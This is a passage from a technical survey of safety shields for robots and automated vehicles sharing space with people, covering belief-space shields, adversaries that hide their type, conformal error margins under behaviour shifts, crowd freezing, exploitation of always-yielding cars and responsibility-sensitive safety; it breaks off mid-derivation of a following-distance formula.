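Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when the model lacks the person's true goal. Their robot's model included two goals, and the person walked straight towards a third point midway between them. A standard Bayesian forecast, with no confidence estimate, gave too little probability to the path straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. The thresholded set avoided the collision because a step straight ahead is moderately likely for someone heading to either modelled goal. A missing goal behind the person would be harder to handle, since a step backwards is unlikely under both modelled goals and could fall below the threshold.

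A careful person who walks around a spill can look irrational to a robot that doesn't account for the spill, because the route seems longer than necessary. The robot's confidence then falls, and its forecast spreads in all directions, even over the spill, where a careful person is least likely to step. The robot becomes more cautious without identifying why the person moved, and it may stay cautious for a while. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, a robot that is 90% sure a person is moving at random needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that they are walking straight. It takes longest when the person keeps veering 15 degrees off the line.

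Courteous driving causes the same problem. Tian and colleagues tested a version of their shield that assumed the human driver would ignore the robot. When a driver slowed down to let the robot in, the behavior did not fit the model, so the model's confidence fell and the shield intervened about as often as the worst-case one. This error reduced the robot's progress but caused no collisions.

A sudden change of intent is more dangerous because it comes when confidence is high. In the two-action example, after ten good choices in a row the robot is 99.8% sure that β = 3. One bad choice reduces this only to 98%, and with δ = 10% the worse action returns to W only after a second. Fisac and colleagues reduce this delay by mixing the belief with a uniform one at every step, so that old evidence fades. If a tenth of the belief returns to an even split each time, one bad choice returns the worse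 action to W. Like the adaptive error margins in the previous section, however, the method reacts only after the first surprise. The problem also arises on highways. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) notes that forecasts can get worse at the start of a lane change because the predictor does not recognise it in time.

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate the longest time a robot could need to recognise a person's intention. In their example, a car turns left across the path of an oncoming driver who may go straight or turn. The car guards against both possibilities at first and later commits to the one it considers likelier. When it started with the wrong belief and committed after a third of a second, the two cars overlapped by 1.55 m on average at their closest.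 When it waited for the calculated time, they stayed 0.54 m apart. This is useful against a wrong first guess, but the calculation assumes a single fixed intention, so a driver who changes their mind after the car has committed can still cause a crash. (Some shields go further and take their own future learning into account when they plan, as the next section describes.)

### Why low β is not a worst-case adversary

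A robot that models a person with β near 0 expects them to move almost at random, so it may not be prepared for someone who wants a collision. Random steps tend to cancel out. Suppose a person steps towards the robot's path or away from it with equal probability, and reaches the path only after seven steps towards it in a row. The probability of this is 1 in 128, or 0.8%, so a planner with a 1% limit allows the risk. In the worst-case game, the person takes all seven steps towards the path, and the shield has to account for them.

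People walking around a spill choose a direction and keep to it, but a model of random steps assigns a low probability to such paths. This may explain why the quadcopter with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people at the coffee spill than the adaptive one did.

The difference disappears if the shield uses low confidence to enlarge W and then plays the worst-case game within it. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so all of them stay in W if the threshold is small enough. Tian and colleagues' shield returns to the full worst case in this way, but Nakamura and Bansal's does not. At full confidence, Nakamura and Bansal keep only the central 7.5% of each predicted bell curve, because the calculation lets the driver hold extreme values for the whole three seconds, so a wider interval would make the car too cautious. At the lowest confidence the interval is nearly six times as wide, but it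 still covers only about 41% of the original curve.

A hostile agent can exploit even a shield that is able to return to worst-case assumptions, because the shield's restrictions depend on the behavior observed so far. An adversary could walk predictably until the robot's predictions are confident and W is small, wait for the robot to come close, and then turn. By the time the robot updates its belief, it may already be in a state that is safe under the small W but not under the full one.

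## Shields that learn about the other agent as they act

The shields in the previous section relax the assumed action set W as they learn about a person. At each moment they derive W from their current belief and calculate safety as though that belief would never change. This can make a car too cautious, because the calculation ignores what the car will soon learn, or lead it to take too much risk, because a reassuring belief may change after the car has committed to a maneuver. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes learning in the safety calculation by using a belief-space shield, which treats its belief about the other agent as part of the state, alongside positions and speeds.

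### How the idea developed

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues combined a person's position and a robot's belief about that person in one reachability calculation. Each step the person might take changed both, and the new belief determined which steps the robot considered likely next. Bajcsy and colleagues used the same combined state to calculate how long a robot could need to recognise a person's intention. Neither calculation included the robot's own actions, so both treated the robot as observing the person without influencing them.

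Other methods use information the robot will gain later. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models a car and a hidden road user as opponents in a worst-case game. The car can drive less cautiously because it can start avoiding the other road user as soon as they come into view. *SHARP* (2021) describes a planner that weighs progress against the risk that unlikely human behaviour will trigger the shield and force an emergency manoeuvre. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) lets a robot quickly look up a new reachable set whenever its confidence in a person changes, but the method still treats the current confidence as fixed within each set.

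### Solving the game over positions and beliefs

The designer lists the types of agent that the shield might meet and gives each type θ its own set of possible actions, W_θ(x). A type can be a destination, a kind of road user or a state of attention. The belief b assigns a probability to each type, and the shield updates it after every observation. W contains the actions of all types whose probability is at least a threshold ε:

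W(x, b) = every action that lies in W_θ(x) for some type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

The worst-case recursion then becomes

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w in W(x, b) of V(x′, b′) }

where x′ is the next physical state and b′ is the belief after observing w. The margin g still depends only on the physical state, but whether a state is safe now also depends on the belief. The same positions and speeds can be safe when the shield is sure that it faces a pedestrian and unsafe when it is not.

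In the road-crossing example, the person may be a pedestrian (up to 2 m/s in either direction) or a Segway rider (up to 8 m/s, forwards only). A shield might model each type's speed as centred on the middle of its range, 0 for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a rider, with a standard deviation of 4 m/s for both. Each type starts with a probability of 50%, and the shield drops a type if its probability falls below 20%. If the person stands still, the probability of a Segway falls to 38%, 27% and then 18% over three observations. The shield then drops the Segway type, and W shrinks to what a pedestrian can do.

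A dropped type returns as soon as its probability reaches the threshold again, and the recursion takes this into account. Suppose the shield drops the pedestrian type after fast movement. A rider may still slow to walking pace, which makes a pedestrian more likely and brings back the possibility that the person will turn around. V includes this sequence, so the shield keeps enough distance to handle it. If ε is zero, no type is ever dropped, and the game is the ordinary worst-case game over all the listed types.

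### The inference hypothesis

The safety proof uses the same induction as before, but it assumes what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that the other agent's actual action lies in W(x, b) at every step. This means the shield must already give a probability of at least ε to some type that could take that action. The system never enters the failure set F if this hypothesis holds, V is exact, and the system starts with V ≥ 0. The other agent may be hostile and try to mislead the shield, as long as its actions stay within W.

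An agent is physically able to violate this condition. The designer assumes that the shield will receive enough evidence of a type before the agent does something only that type would do. This is plausible for someone crossing a motorway, who normally has to approach the edge first, but less so for the Segway rider, who could stand still for three observations and then set off at 8 m/s. The next observation would return the Segway's probability to 50%, but the rider would already have made a move the shield had not accounted for.

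The belief-space shield therefore only partly protects against an agent that behaves predictably and then changes course. It handles a change that happens through a series of plausible actions, but not a sudden action that only an agent of a dropped type would take.

Violating the hypothesis does not always cause harm. In one simulated run, Hu and colleagues started the car with a 92% belief that a person would not cross, and the person later reversed direction in a way that was possible only under types already dropped from consideration. The belief-space shield recovered and the car passed safely. A car that planned only for the most likely type crashed, as did one that never reconsidered the types it had dropped. With a worst-case shield, the car stopped and did not get past within 10 seconds.

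### How an adversary can deceive the shield

An adversary gains by staying ambiguous, because W is largest when every type is plausible. In the example, the person can do this by walking forwards at 2 m/s, halfway between the two expected speeds. This speed is equally likely under both types, so the belief stays at 50%. The person can then wait for the car to commit before acting like whichever type is more dangerous.

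Hu observed a similar strategy in simulation, where a trained adversary kept the belief close to uniform. In a trial Hu and colleagues describe, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements for the first 4.4 seconds. The car then turned left, and the person responded with a movement that showed they were a pedestrian. A pedestrian could not move back quickly enough to block the car, so the car turned right and passed in front. The recursion produces this probing without a separate rule because u can affect the future belief through the other agent's response.

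Bajcsy and colleagues calculated that a person who wants to hide their destination for as long as possible would walk in zigzags. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with a secret goal and a defender who must decide where to place defences. In equilibrium, the attacker chooses randomly between the shortest paths and longer ones, giving up some speed to mislead the defender. Few pedestrians have a reason to hide where they are going, but someone who hesitates at the kerb can unintentionally be just as ambiguous.

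One way to prevent this kind of manipulation is to ignore probabilities and keep every possibility that the observations have not ruled out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) does this for an agent that cannot observe its full state. The shield tracks the set of states the system could be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. At the road crossing, this shield would rule out a pedestrian after seeing someone move at 3 m/s, but it would never rule out a Segway because someone stood still. An adversary could not trick the shield into ruling out a real possibility, but the shield would often remain as cautious as a worst-case shield. The set of possible states can also become very large. *Compositional shield synthesis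 for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to limit its size.

### Tests against people who hide their type

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified crossing with five state variables, which they could solve accurately on a grid. In 1,000 trials, neither the worst-case shield nor the belief-space shield failed while the inference hypothesis held. The belief-space shield took 4.73 seconds on average and the worst-case shield 6.27 seconds. A car that planned only for the most likely type was slightly faster, at 4.49 seconds, but failed in 11% of trials. When the person could also act like types whose probability was as low as 5%, below the shield's 20% threshold, the belief-space shield failed in 3.3% of trials and the worst-case shield in none.

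The full problem has 18 variables: seven for the physical state, two for the kind of road user and nine for possible destinations. That is far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained neural networks by adversarial reinforcement learning. Hu reports that in 1,000 trials against an adversarial person, the belief-space shield kept the car safe in 94.3% and completed the task in 99.8%. A neural shield trained the same way, but using only the physical state, kept the car safe in 77.7% and completed the task in 37.6%.

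These completion rates count every trial that did not run past 10 seconds, including some in which the car crashed or left the road. The 2023 paper gives the same failure rates for this system but counts failures as incomplete. On that measure, the belief-space shield succeeded in 94.1% of trials and the physical-state shield in only 15.4%. The paper also tested other kinds of behaviour:

| Person's behaviour | Belief-space shield: failed | Belief-space shield: failed or ran out of time | Physical-state shield: failed | Physical-state shield: failed or ran out of time |
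|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary that obeys the inference hypothesis | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| The same adversary, free to break it | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Adversary that ignores the car's belief | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 81.2% |
| Person heading for a destination, with some randomness | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

The belief-space shield did much better than the physical-state shield in three of the four cases, including the most ordinary one. But when the adversary could break the inference hypothesis, the belief-space shield failed more than four times as often. Its advantage depends on the hypothesis being close to true.

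The physical-state shield's failures are consistent with the exact worst-case theory, in which a shield cannot fail from inside its safe set while W is correct. The grid version never failed, so the neural version must have failed because of errors in the network or because some trials started outside the true safe set. Discounting is one source of error. Wang and colleagues explain that standard learning methods may not converge on the solution of the original recursion, so researchers train on a discounted version that gives extra weight to the present margin. The solution of the discounted version approaches the true V only as the discounting disappears, and the network adds further errors.

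The table gives further evidence that these numbers depend on the adversary's training. The physical-state shield's failure rate fell from 22.3% to 8.1% when the adversary had more freedom. A perfect adversary would do at least as well with more freedom, so the trained one evidently did not exploit this shield as well as it could have.

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to an intersection from a Waymo dataset, using a neural trajectory predictor as the learning process. The predictor's 64 possible manoeuvres brought the state to 200 dimensions. The adversarial driver learned that small deviations could greatly change the car's forecast. A planner that only replanned with each new forecast crashed in the adversarial tests, while the belief-space shield slowed down early and got through. The result suggests the approach can work with modern predictors, but the study covered only one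 intersection.

### Certifying the shield by sampling

Since the neural shield has no exact guarantee, Hu certifies it statistically, using a method that Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, developed for shields without beliefs. It works like the sampling check described earlier for neural safe sets, but it tolerates some failures. If k of N runs from random starting states fail, they look for a failure rate ε̂ that satisfies

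Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) ε̂ⁱ (1 − ε̂)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε̂. If it is at most β, the true rate is no higher than ε̂, with confidence 1 − β. For k = 0 this reduces to the earlier condition. Tolerating a few failures can be worthwhile. In a problem with three cars, Lin and Bansal accepted a certified safety level of 99.974% instead of 99.999%, which enlarged the certified set by about 45%.

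Hu's 20,000 simulated encounters included 438 failures (2.19%), 338 of which coincided with failed inference. With β = 10⁻⁵, this result certifies a safety level of 97.34%.

The simplest way to raise the certified level is to accept only states with a higher V. Raising the minimum V from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level to 98.7%, but this shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the inference works well. Hu instead restricts use of the shield to a trusted inference region. A classifier, trained on a million simulated starting states, predicts whether the person will stay within W for the whole encounter. On test data it rejected 4.67% of states and misclassified 0.92%. The shield takes control only if V is high enough and the classifier predicts that the person will stay within W. Otherwise the car returns control to a human driver or switches to a more conservative shield.

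The certified safety level rose to 99.21%, based on 20,000 new runs that started in the trusted region, of which 107 failed. Inference had failed in 101 of those 107, so the classifier had missed some dangerous cases. Safety improved substantially for a small loss of coverage, but the 99.21% does not apply to the rejected states, where safety depends entirely on the driver or the backup shield.

The certificate also holds only for the fixed adversary used in the simulations. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this adversary, which seems reasonable, but a different adversary could cause many more. In the 2023 tests, the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the adversary no longer had to obey the inference hypothesis.

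Finally, Hu assumes that the agents' control inputs do not change the distribution of interactions, and acknowledges that this may fail if the shield's actions strongly influence the other agent. The assumption fits poorly with a belief-space shield, which may provoke a reaction in order to learn about the other agent. The simulations include the adversary's reactions, but real people may react differently.

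## What happens when other agents react to the shielded agent

Most forecast-based shields predict where other agents will go and plan around that prediction, assuming that the shielded agent's actions won't affect how the others move. But people step aside for a robot, hurry to get past it, or stop to see what it will do. A shield that ignores these reactions can be too cautious when people would have made room, or not cautious enough when the robot's own motion makes people move in ways that the shield's error margin does not cover.

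A worst-case shield keeps its guarantee when other agents react, because the assumed action set W contains every possible reaction. But the guarantee cannot depend on their cooperation, so the shielded agent is even more likely to get stuck.

### The freezing robot

The freezing robot problem affects planners that use forecasts as well as worst-case shields. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once a crowd is complex enough, such a planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists.

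The problem arises because the region each person might occupy grows with time, and in a dense crowd these regions together cover the whole floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an "uncertainty explosion". Trautman and Krause, however, argued that forecast accuracy has little to do with the problem. For example, a robot 60 cm wide might meet two people walking side by side towards it in a narrow corridor, with a 40 cm gap between them. Even a perfect forecast of how they would walk without the robot leaves it no way through. In practice, each of them moves 10 cm aside and the robot passes.

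Trautman and Krause's planner forecasts the paths of the robot and the people around it jointly. It starts with a separate forecast for each agent, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that is small if any two agents come close. As a result, the people and the robot both give way a little in the most probable combinations. The robot follows its own path from the most probable one.

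*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs in which a robot crossed six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At about one person per square metre, an extended version of the joint planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation took longer and behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Sharp evasive moves are themselves dangerous in a crowd. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot in every run, which probably affected how people behaved. People had to notice the robot before they could make room for it, and the first design was nearly invisible in a crowd, so the researchers gave it a human-sized torso, a head and a sun hat.

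A robot's performance can degrade before it stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance was three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. A car that creeps across a junction has a mild form of the same problem.

Counting on cooperation is also risky, because not everyone cooperates. In *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Fernandez and colleagues put a robot in a public atrium and watched how people responded. Some shared the work of avoiding a collision, some kept well away, and others walked closely in front of the robot without yielding. The researchers then simulated all three types. When four agents crossed paths, a robot that expected everyone to share the work would have collided in 70% of trials if nothing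 had checked its actions.

Lo and colleagues compared three planners that do include a check. One assumed the worst case throughout and lost 4.95 seconds on average compared with a straight run to the goal. Another expected cooperation and slowed down whenever a collision became possible, losing 3.35 seconds. Their own planner expected cooperation for most of its path but assumed the worst for the stage at which a collision could happen. It lost 3.22 seconds and made 55% fewer unplanned slowdowns than the planner that checked only at the last moment. None of the three had a collision in 20 trials, but a robot moving at 0.3 m/s or slower could not be counted as colliding, because Lo and colleagues reasoned that people easily avoid slow objects.

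### How a margin changes the behaviour it measures

A policy-induced shift is a change in other agents' behaviour caused by a change in the shielded agent's own policy. It is a particular problem for shields whose error margin is measured from recorded encounters. The margin changes the shielded agent's plans, and people respond to the new plans, so their movements no longer resemble the recordings. For instance, people who cross in front of a slow car may behave differently once the car speeds up. The margin may then be wrong, because its statistical guarantee requires the recorded and new encounters to be exchangeable, and they no longer are.

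A small example shows how this loop can behave. Suppose that when a robot uses a margin of r metres, people respond in such a way that the margin it really needs is

r′ = 1 + 0.5r

With no margin, the robot would need 1 m, and each metre of margin it adds creates another half metre of error, perhaps because its wider detours surprise people. If the engineers start at 0 m and recalibrate repeatedly, they get 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. If they start at 4 m, they get 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Both sequences approach 2 m, where the margin the robot needs equals the margin it has.

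Now suppose that people react more strongly:

r′ = 1 + 1.2r

Starting from 1 m, the margin grows to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 m, and it grows without limit from any positive start. No margin is large enough, because 1 + 1.2r is always greater than r. Eventually the robot finds no valid plan and has to rely on its fallback action.

The margin settles if changing r by a metre changes r′ by less than a metre in either direction, because the distance to the settling point then shrinks in every round. But the robot can still be unsafe before the margin settles. In the first example, a robot that starts from 0 has too small a margin in every round, while one that starts from 4 always has more than it needs.

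A wider margin can also do harm. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a shield that fails even though every calibration run was safe. The state is a single number x that must not fall below 0. In the engineers' model, a positive input raises x, but in reality it lowers x. The calibration runs use a constant negative input, which raises x, so x never falls below 0. The shield then measures the model's error, adds it to its safety condition as a margin, and applies a strong positive input near 0. This pushes x below 0, and a larger margin makes the push stronger. The error here is in the model of the machine itself, but a person who always dodges to the same side as the robot could have a similar effect.

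### Repeating the calibration

One remedy is to simulate how people will respond before the robot moves. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot first plans with no margin. A simulator then generates crowds that react to this plan, and the method calculates a margin from the forecast errors in those simulations. The robot replans with the new margin, and these steps repeat until the plan stops changing or the method reaches a set number of rounds.

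The guarantee holds only if the plan settles and the planner can find a path that respects the margin. It also weakens as the number of people and time steps grows. If the permitted failure rate is α for each person and time step, the probability that the robot keeps clear of N people for T steps is at least 1 − αNT. With the paper's settings of α = 5% and T = 5, this lower bound is 75% for one person. For ten people it is 1 − 2.5, which is negative, so it guarantees nothing about the crowd as a whole.

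In 100 simulated runs among ten people, each person stayed within the margin 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a margin calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. Both are well above the 75% target. Despite the better coverage, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 runs, compared with 99 with the fixed margin, though it was slightly faster. One round of simulation worked as well as ten, which Huang and colleagues attribute to using the same crowd model in the planner and the tests. With real people, the method's performance would be limited by how accurately the simulator models their behavior.

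Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set the margin without modelling how other agents react. They let the robot drive, record what the other agents do, recalculate the margin, and repeat until it stops changing. To avoid sudden jumps, they set each new margin to a weighted average of the old one and the one just measured. They prove that the process settles if two sensitivities multiply to less than 1: how much the measured margin changes when behaviour changes, and how much behaviour changes when the margin changes. Their product plays the same role as the 0.5 and 1.2 in the example above.

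The method was tested in simulation. With two agents, only the shielded one used a margin, and the other was allowed to leave it in up to 15% of cases. With three agents, all of them used margins, and the limit was 10%.

| Agents | Margin | Positions outside the margin | Runs with a collision | Goal reached without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
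| 2 | Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained each time | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated repeatedly | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained each time | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

The single calibration gave a margin that was far too large with two agents, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three agents, the margin was much too small, and other agents left it four times as often as the limit allowed. An engineer therefore cannot correct for people's reactions just by enlarging the margin slightly, because it may already be too large.

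Recalibration's probabilistic guarantee applies only once behaviour has settled, and it can be hard to tell when that has happened. In the three-agent test without retraining, the margin stopped changing after four rounds but began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued the test. Recalibration also starts with no margin, a setting in which 43% of the two-agent runs ended in a collision, so the early rounds would have to take place in simulation or at harmless speeds.

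### Enlarging the margin before each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee that holds in every round. They start with a margin that is safe for any policy the robot might use, then reduce it in steps. Before each step, they calculate how far the planned change could alter other agents' paths and add that amount to the new margin.

Let r be the current margin and q the margin that the latest recordings require. The new margin r⁺ has to satisfy

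r⁺ ≥ q + κ |r⁺ − r|

Here κ is the most that other agents' paths can shift for each metre by which the margin changes. It is the product of two bounds, one on how much the robot's plan depends on the margin and one on how much other agents' paths depend on the plan. If q is smaller than r and κ is less than 1, the smallest margin that satisfies the condition is

r⁺ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

Suppose people become less predictable as the robot comes closer, so that a robot using a margin of r metres needs a margin of 3 − 0.5r metres. Recordings made with a 4 m margin show that 1 m would have been enough. Plain recalibration would set the margin to 1 m, but the robot would then drive much closer to people and need 2.5 m. With κ = 0.5, the formula gives (1 + 2) / 1.5 = 2 m, which is exactly the margin the robot needs when it uses 2 m.

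The guarantee has the same form as the one for an ordinary margin, here with 95% confidence and a target rate of 90%. The confidence applies to each round separately, so the risk that at least one round has an inadequate margin grows with the number of rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also prove that the margin settles, up to sampling error, if κ is less than 1/3.

One experiment tested this on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, using a forecast that ignores the pedestrian's reaction. The margin settled at about 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed within that distance of the forecast at the target rate throughout. With plain recalibration, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and then recovered. With a single calibration, the margin was about 0.54 m and coverage also collapsed. The experiment clearly shows that a shift in behavior can invalidate a margin,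 but it is weaker evidence about the danger to people. The pedestrian always reacts by moving away from the car, so many departures from the forecast would have been harmless.

The hard part is finding κ. The method assumes that a small change in the robot's plan causes only a proportionately small change in what people do. But a pedestrian may cross if a car approaches at 6 m/s and wait if it approaches at 6.5 m/s, so a slight change in speed can change their position by several metres. A bound large enough to cover such a decision would hardly let the margin shrink. Engineers can estimate κ from data instead, but then the guarantee depends on having recorded the decisions that matter.

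The assumption is more plausible for machines whose software the designers know. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to teams of robots that carry a load, fly in formation or track a target together. The robots calculate a separate margin for each type of robot by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The method allows errors within a mission to depend on one another because it scores the mission as a whole and compares it with other missions. This works because the robots cooperate and their controllers are available for analysis, neither of which is true of strangers in traffic.

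I think a guarantee in every round matters more for a shield than a smaller final margin, because people are exposed to the robot in the early rounds too. Where nobody can bound people's reactions, it seems more realistic to calibrate repeatedly in a good simulator and then run cautious trials, though this offers no guarantee until behaviour settles.

All three methods assume that people respond to a given plan the same way from one round to the next. But people may well change their habits once they learn how a particular kind of vehicle behaves. Recalibration can adjust to these changes, but only after the margin has been wrong for a while.

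### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

In the single-lane bridge example, the two imperfectly rational drivers each drive on 31% of the time if β = 3. If a shielded car that always waits replaces one of them, driving on is worth 1 more than waiting to the remaining human driver, who then drives on 95% of the time. A forecast fitted to encounters between human drivers would be badly wrong, even though the human driver's preferences and rationality have not changed.

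Millard-Ball made this argument about automated cars in general. As *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises it, if a car always yields, taking the gap is the dominant strategy for others (their best choice whatever else happens), which would lead to widespread exploitation. The same paper describes a field experiment in which human drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met an automated vehicle, which Soni and colleagues, who ran the experiment, attributed to drivers exploiting its defensive behaviour. It also cites two other studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than they followed human drivers. Closer following is weaker evidence of exploitation than accepting smaller gaps, since people might also follow closely because they find the car's driving smooth and predictable.

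In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers similarly described the cars as overly cautious, and one said that other drivers "dare to cut in front of it". Passengers also complained of frequent hard braking, which they connected with the car's tendency to yield. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that when other drivers exploit the car's caution, passengers experience discomfort as well as delay.

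*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) proposes a vehicle that does not always yield. The paper models the encounter as Sequential Chicken, a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. Going slow loses time, but a collision is much worse for both. In the solution, each side chooses at random and becomes more likely to yield as the two get closer, but always keeps some probability of not yielding. That risk gives the other side a reason to yield. Soni and Fox argue that the threat need not be a collision, because people also dislike a vehicle coming uncomfortably close.

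They tested this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, each of whom made 20 crossings. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take small steps to match. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, and the model closely predicted how the probability that they had yielded rose as they approached. In the best fit, pedestrians treated a "crash" as only as bad as three seconds of delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be as bad as millions of seconds. They suggest that the low speed and the presence of a safety operator may explain the difference, or that people were avoiding discomfort rather than injury. The study did not compare this vehicle with one that always yields, so it does not show whether the threat reduced exploitation.

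The operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. The operator did the same job as a shield's fallback action, and a few people pushed in further because they knew the operator would protect them.

Not everyone takes advantage of a cautious agent. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), ten people had 224 encounters with a vehicle on a fixed track. Some consistently stopped for it, while others ignored its path even when it gave a warning. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly found people clearing space for robots and adapting to their movements. It also points out that when an automated car stops, others may not be able to tell whether it is yielding, or to whom. People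 who seem to hesitate or push in may therefore sometimes be confused.

A shield limits how far a designer can use threats. If it guarantees that the car will never hit anyone who stays within W, the car cannot credibly threaten to hit them, and people may work this out. But the car does not have to give way while it is well inside the safe set. It can keep its speed while the other agent is far away and brake only when the shield requires it. This makes pushing in slower and less comfortable without weakening the proof. At the bridge, the car could also go first whenever the other car still has room to stop, but only if its shield may assume that the other driver will stop.

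### Other agents that learn during training

Software agents that learn by trial and error can also adapt to a shield, and may do so faster than people because they can have many thousands of encounters. An agent that learns opposite the always-waiting car at the bridge earns 1 every time it drives on and 0 every time it waits, so it soon learns to drive on. Because the other car's shield prevents the crash, the learner never receives the penalty for both cars driving on, which would have taught it to be careful. If it later meets an agent that does not always wait, both may drive onto the bridge.

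Training can also make agents easier to predict. In a second experiment, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues put one shielded quadcopter among five others whose policies came from reinforcement learning. The shield started with a margin of 8 m and reduced it to about 1 m within five rounds, which let the quadcopter make much better progress towards its goal. The other quadcopters stayed within the margin more than 90% of the time and there were no collisions. (The experiment used κ = 0.6, which is above the 1/3 that the convergence proof requires, so the margin can settle in cases the proof does not cover.)

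However, none of the other calibration methods led to collisions either, including a single calibration at the start. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other five quadcopters had trained together with the same policy and collision penalty. Their policy had been trained among careful neighbours, so a change in the shielded quadcopter's margin hardly affected them. Agents that had trained separately, or that gained something by getting in the way, might have reacted much more.

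The five quadcopters had also finished learning before the experiment began. If other agents keep learning while the shield is in use, they can change how they respond to the same plan, and the bound κ no longer covers that change. A designer who controls the other agents can avoid this by calibrating only after their training ends and again after every update. Otherwise, a margin that adapts during operation keeps its long-run average guarantee, but failures may cluster soon after the other agents learn something new. A worst-case shield keeps its guarantee however the others learn, but the shielded agent may make less and less progress as they learn that it always gives way.

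## Assuming that others follow the rules: responsibility-sensitive safety

An error margin measured from recorded behaviour can become wrong when people change how they behave. A rule-following assumption avoids this because the designer takes the assumed action set W from rules fixed in advance, so W stays valid however others react, as long as they follow the rules. The best-known example is responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company.

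Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a self-driving car never to cause an accident and to be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not promise that the car will never be in an accident, because a boxed-in car cannot stop other cars from hitting it. They want to prove that the car is safe because test driving would take too long. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the target is a rate a thousand times lower. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

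The model turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in dangerously close to another car.
3. Do not force your way through, even if you have priority.
4. Take care where something could be hidden from view.
5. Avoid every accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The precise version of these rules has to match how people understand the duty of care, let the car drive without blocking traffic, and be easy to check. Checking is difficult because an action that seems harmless now could make the car responsible for an accident much later, and no computer can search every possible future. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes a solution that pairs a condition with a "proper response" for each driving situation. The car can check the condition from present positions and speeds, and the proper response keeps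 the car safe when started from any state in which the condition holds. A shield can use the condition as its check and the proper response as its fallback action.

### The minimum following distance

The simplest case is a single-lane road on which one car follows another and nobody reverses. The model has four parameters:

- ρ, the follower's response time
- a, the most the follower may accelerate during the response time
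- b, the least the follower brakes after the response time
- B, the hardest the leader may brake

Only B is an assumption about the other agent. The other three describe the shielded car, so its designer can make sure they are true.

Let v be the follower's speed and v′ the leader's. In the worst case, the leader immediately brakes at B until it stops, which takes a distance of v′²/(2B). The follower accelerates at a for ρ seconds, travelling vρ + ½aρ² and reaching a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b and travels another (v + aρ)²/(2b). It stops behind the leader if the initial gap is at least

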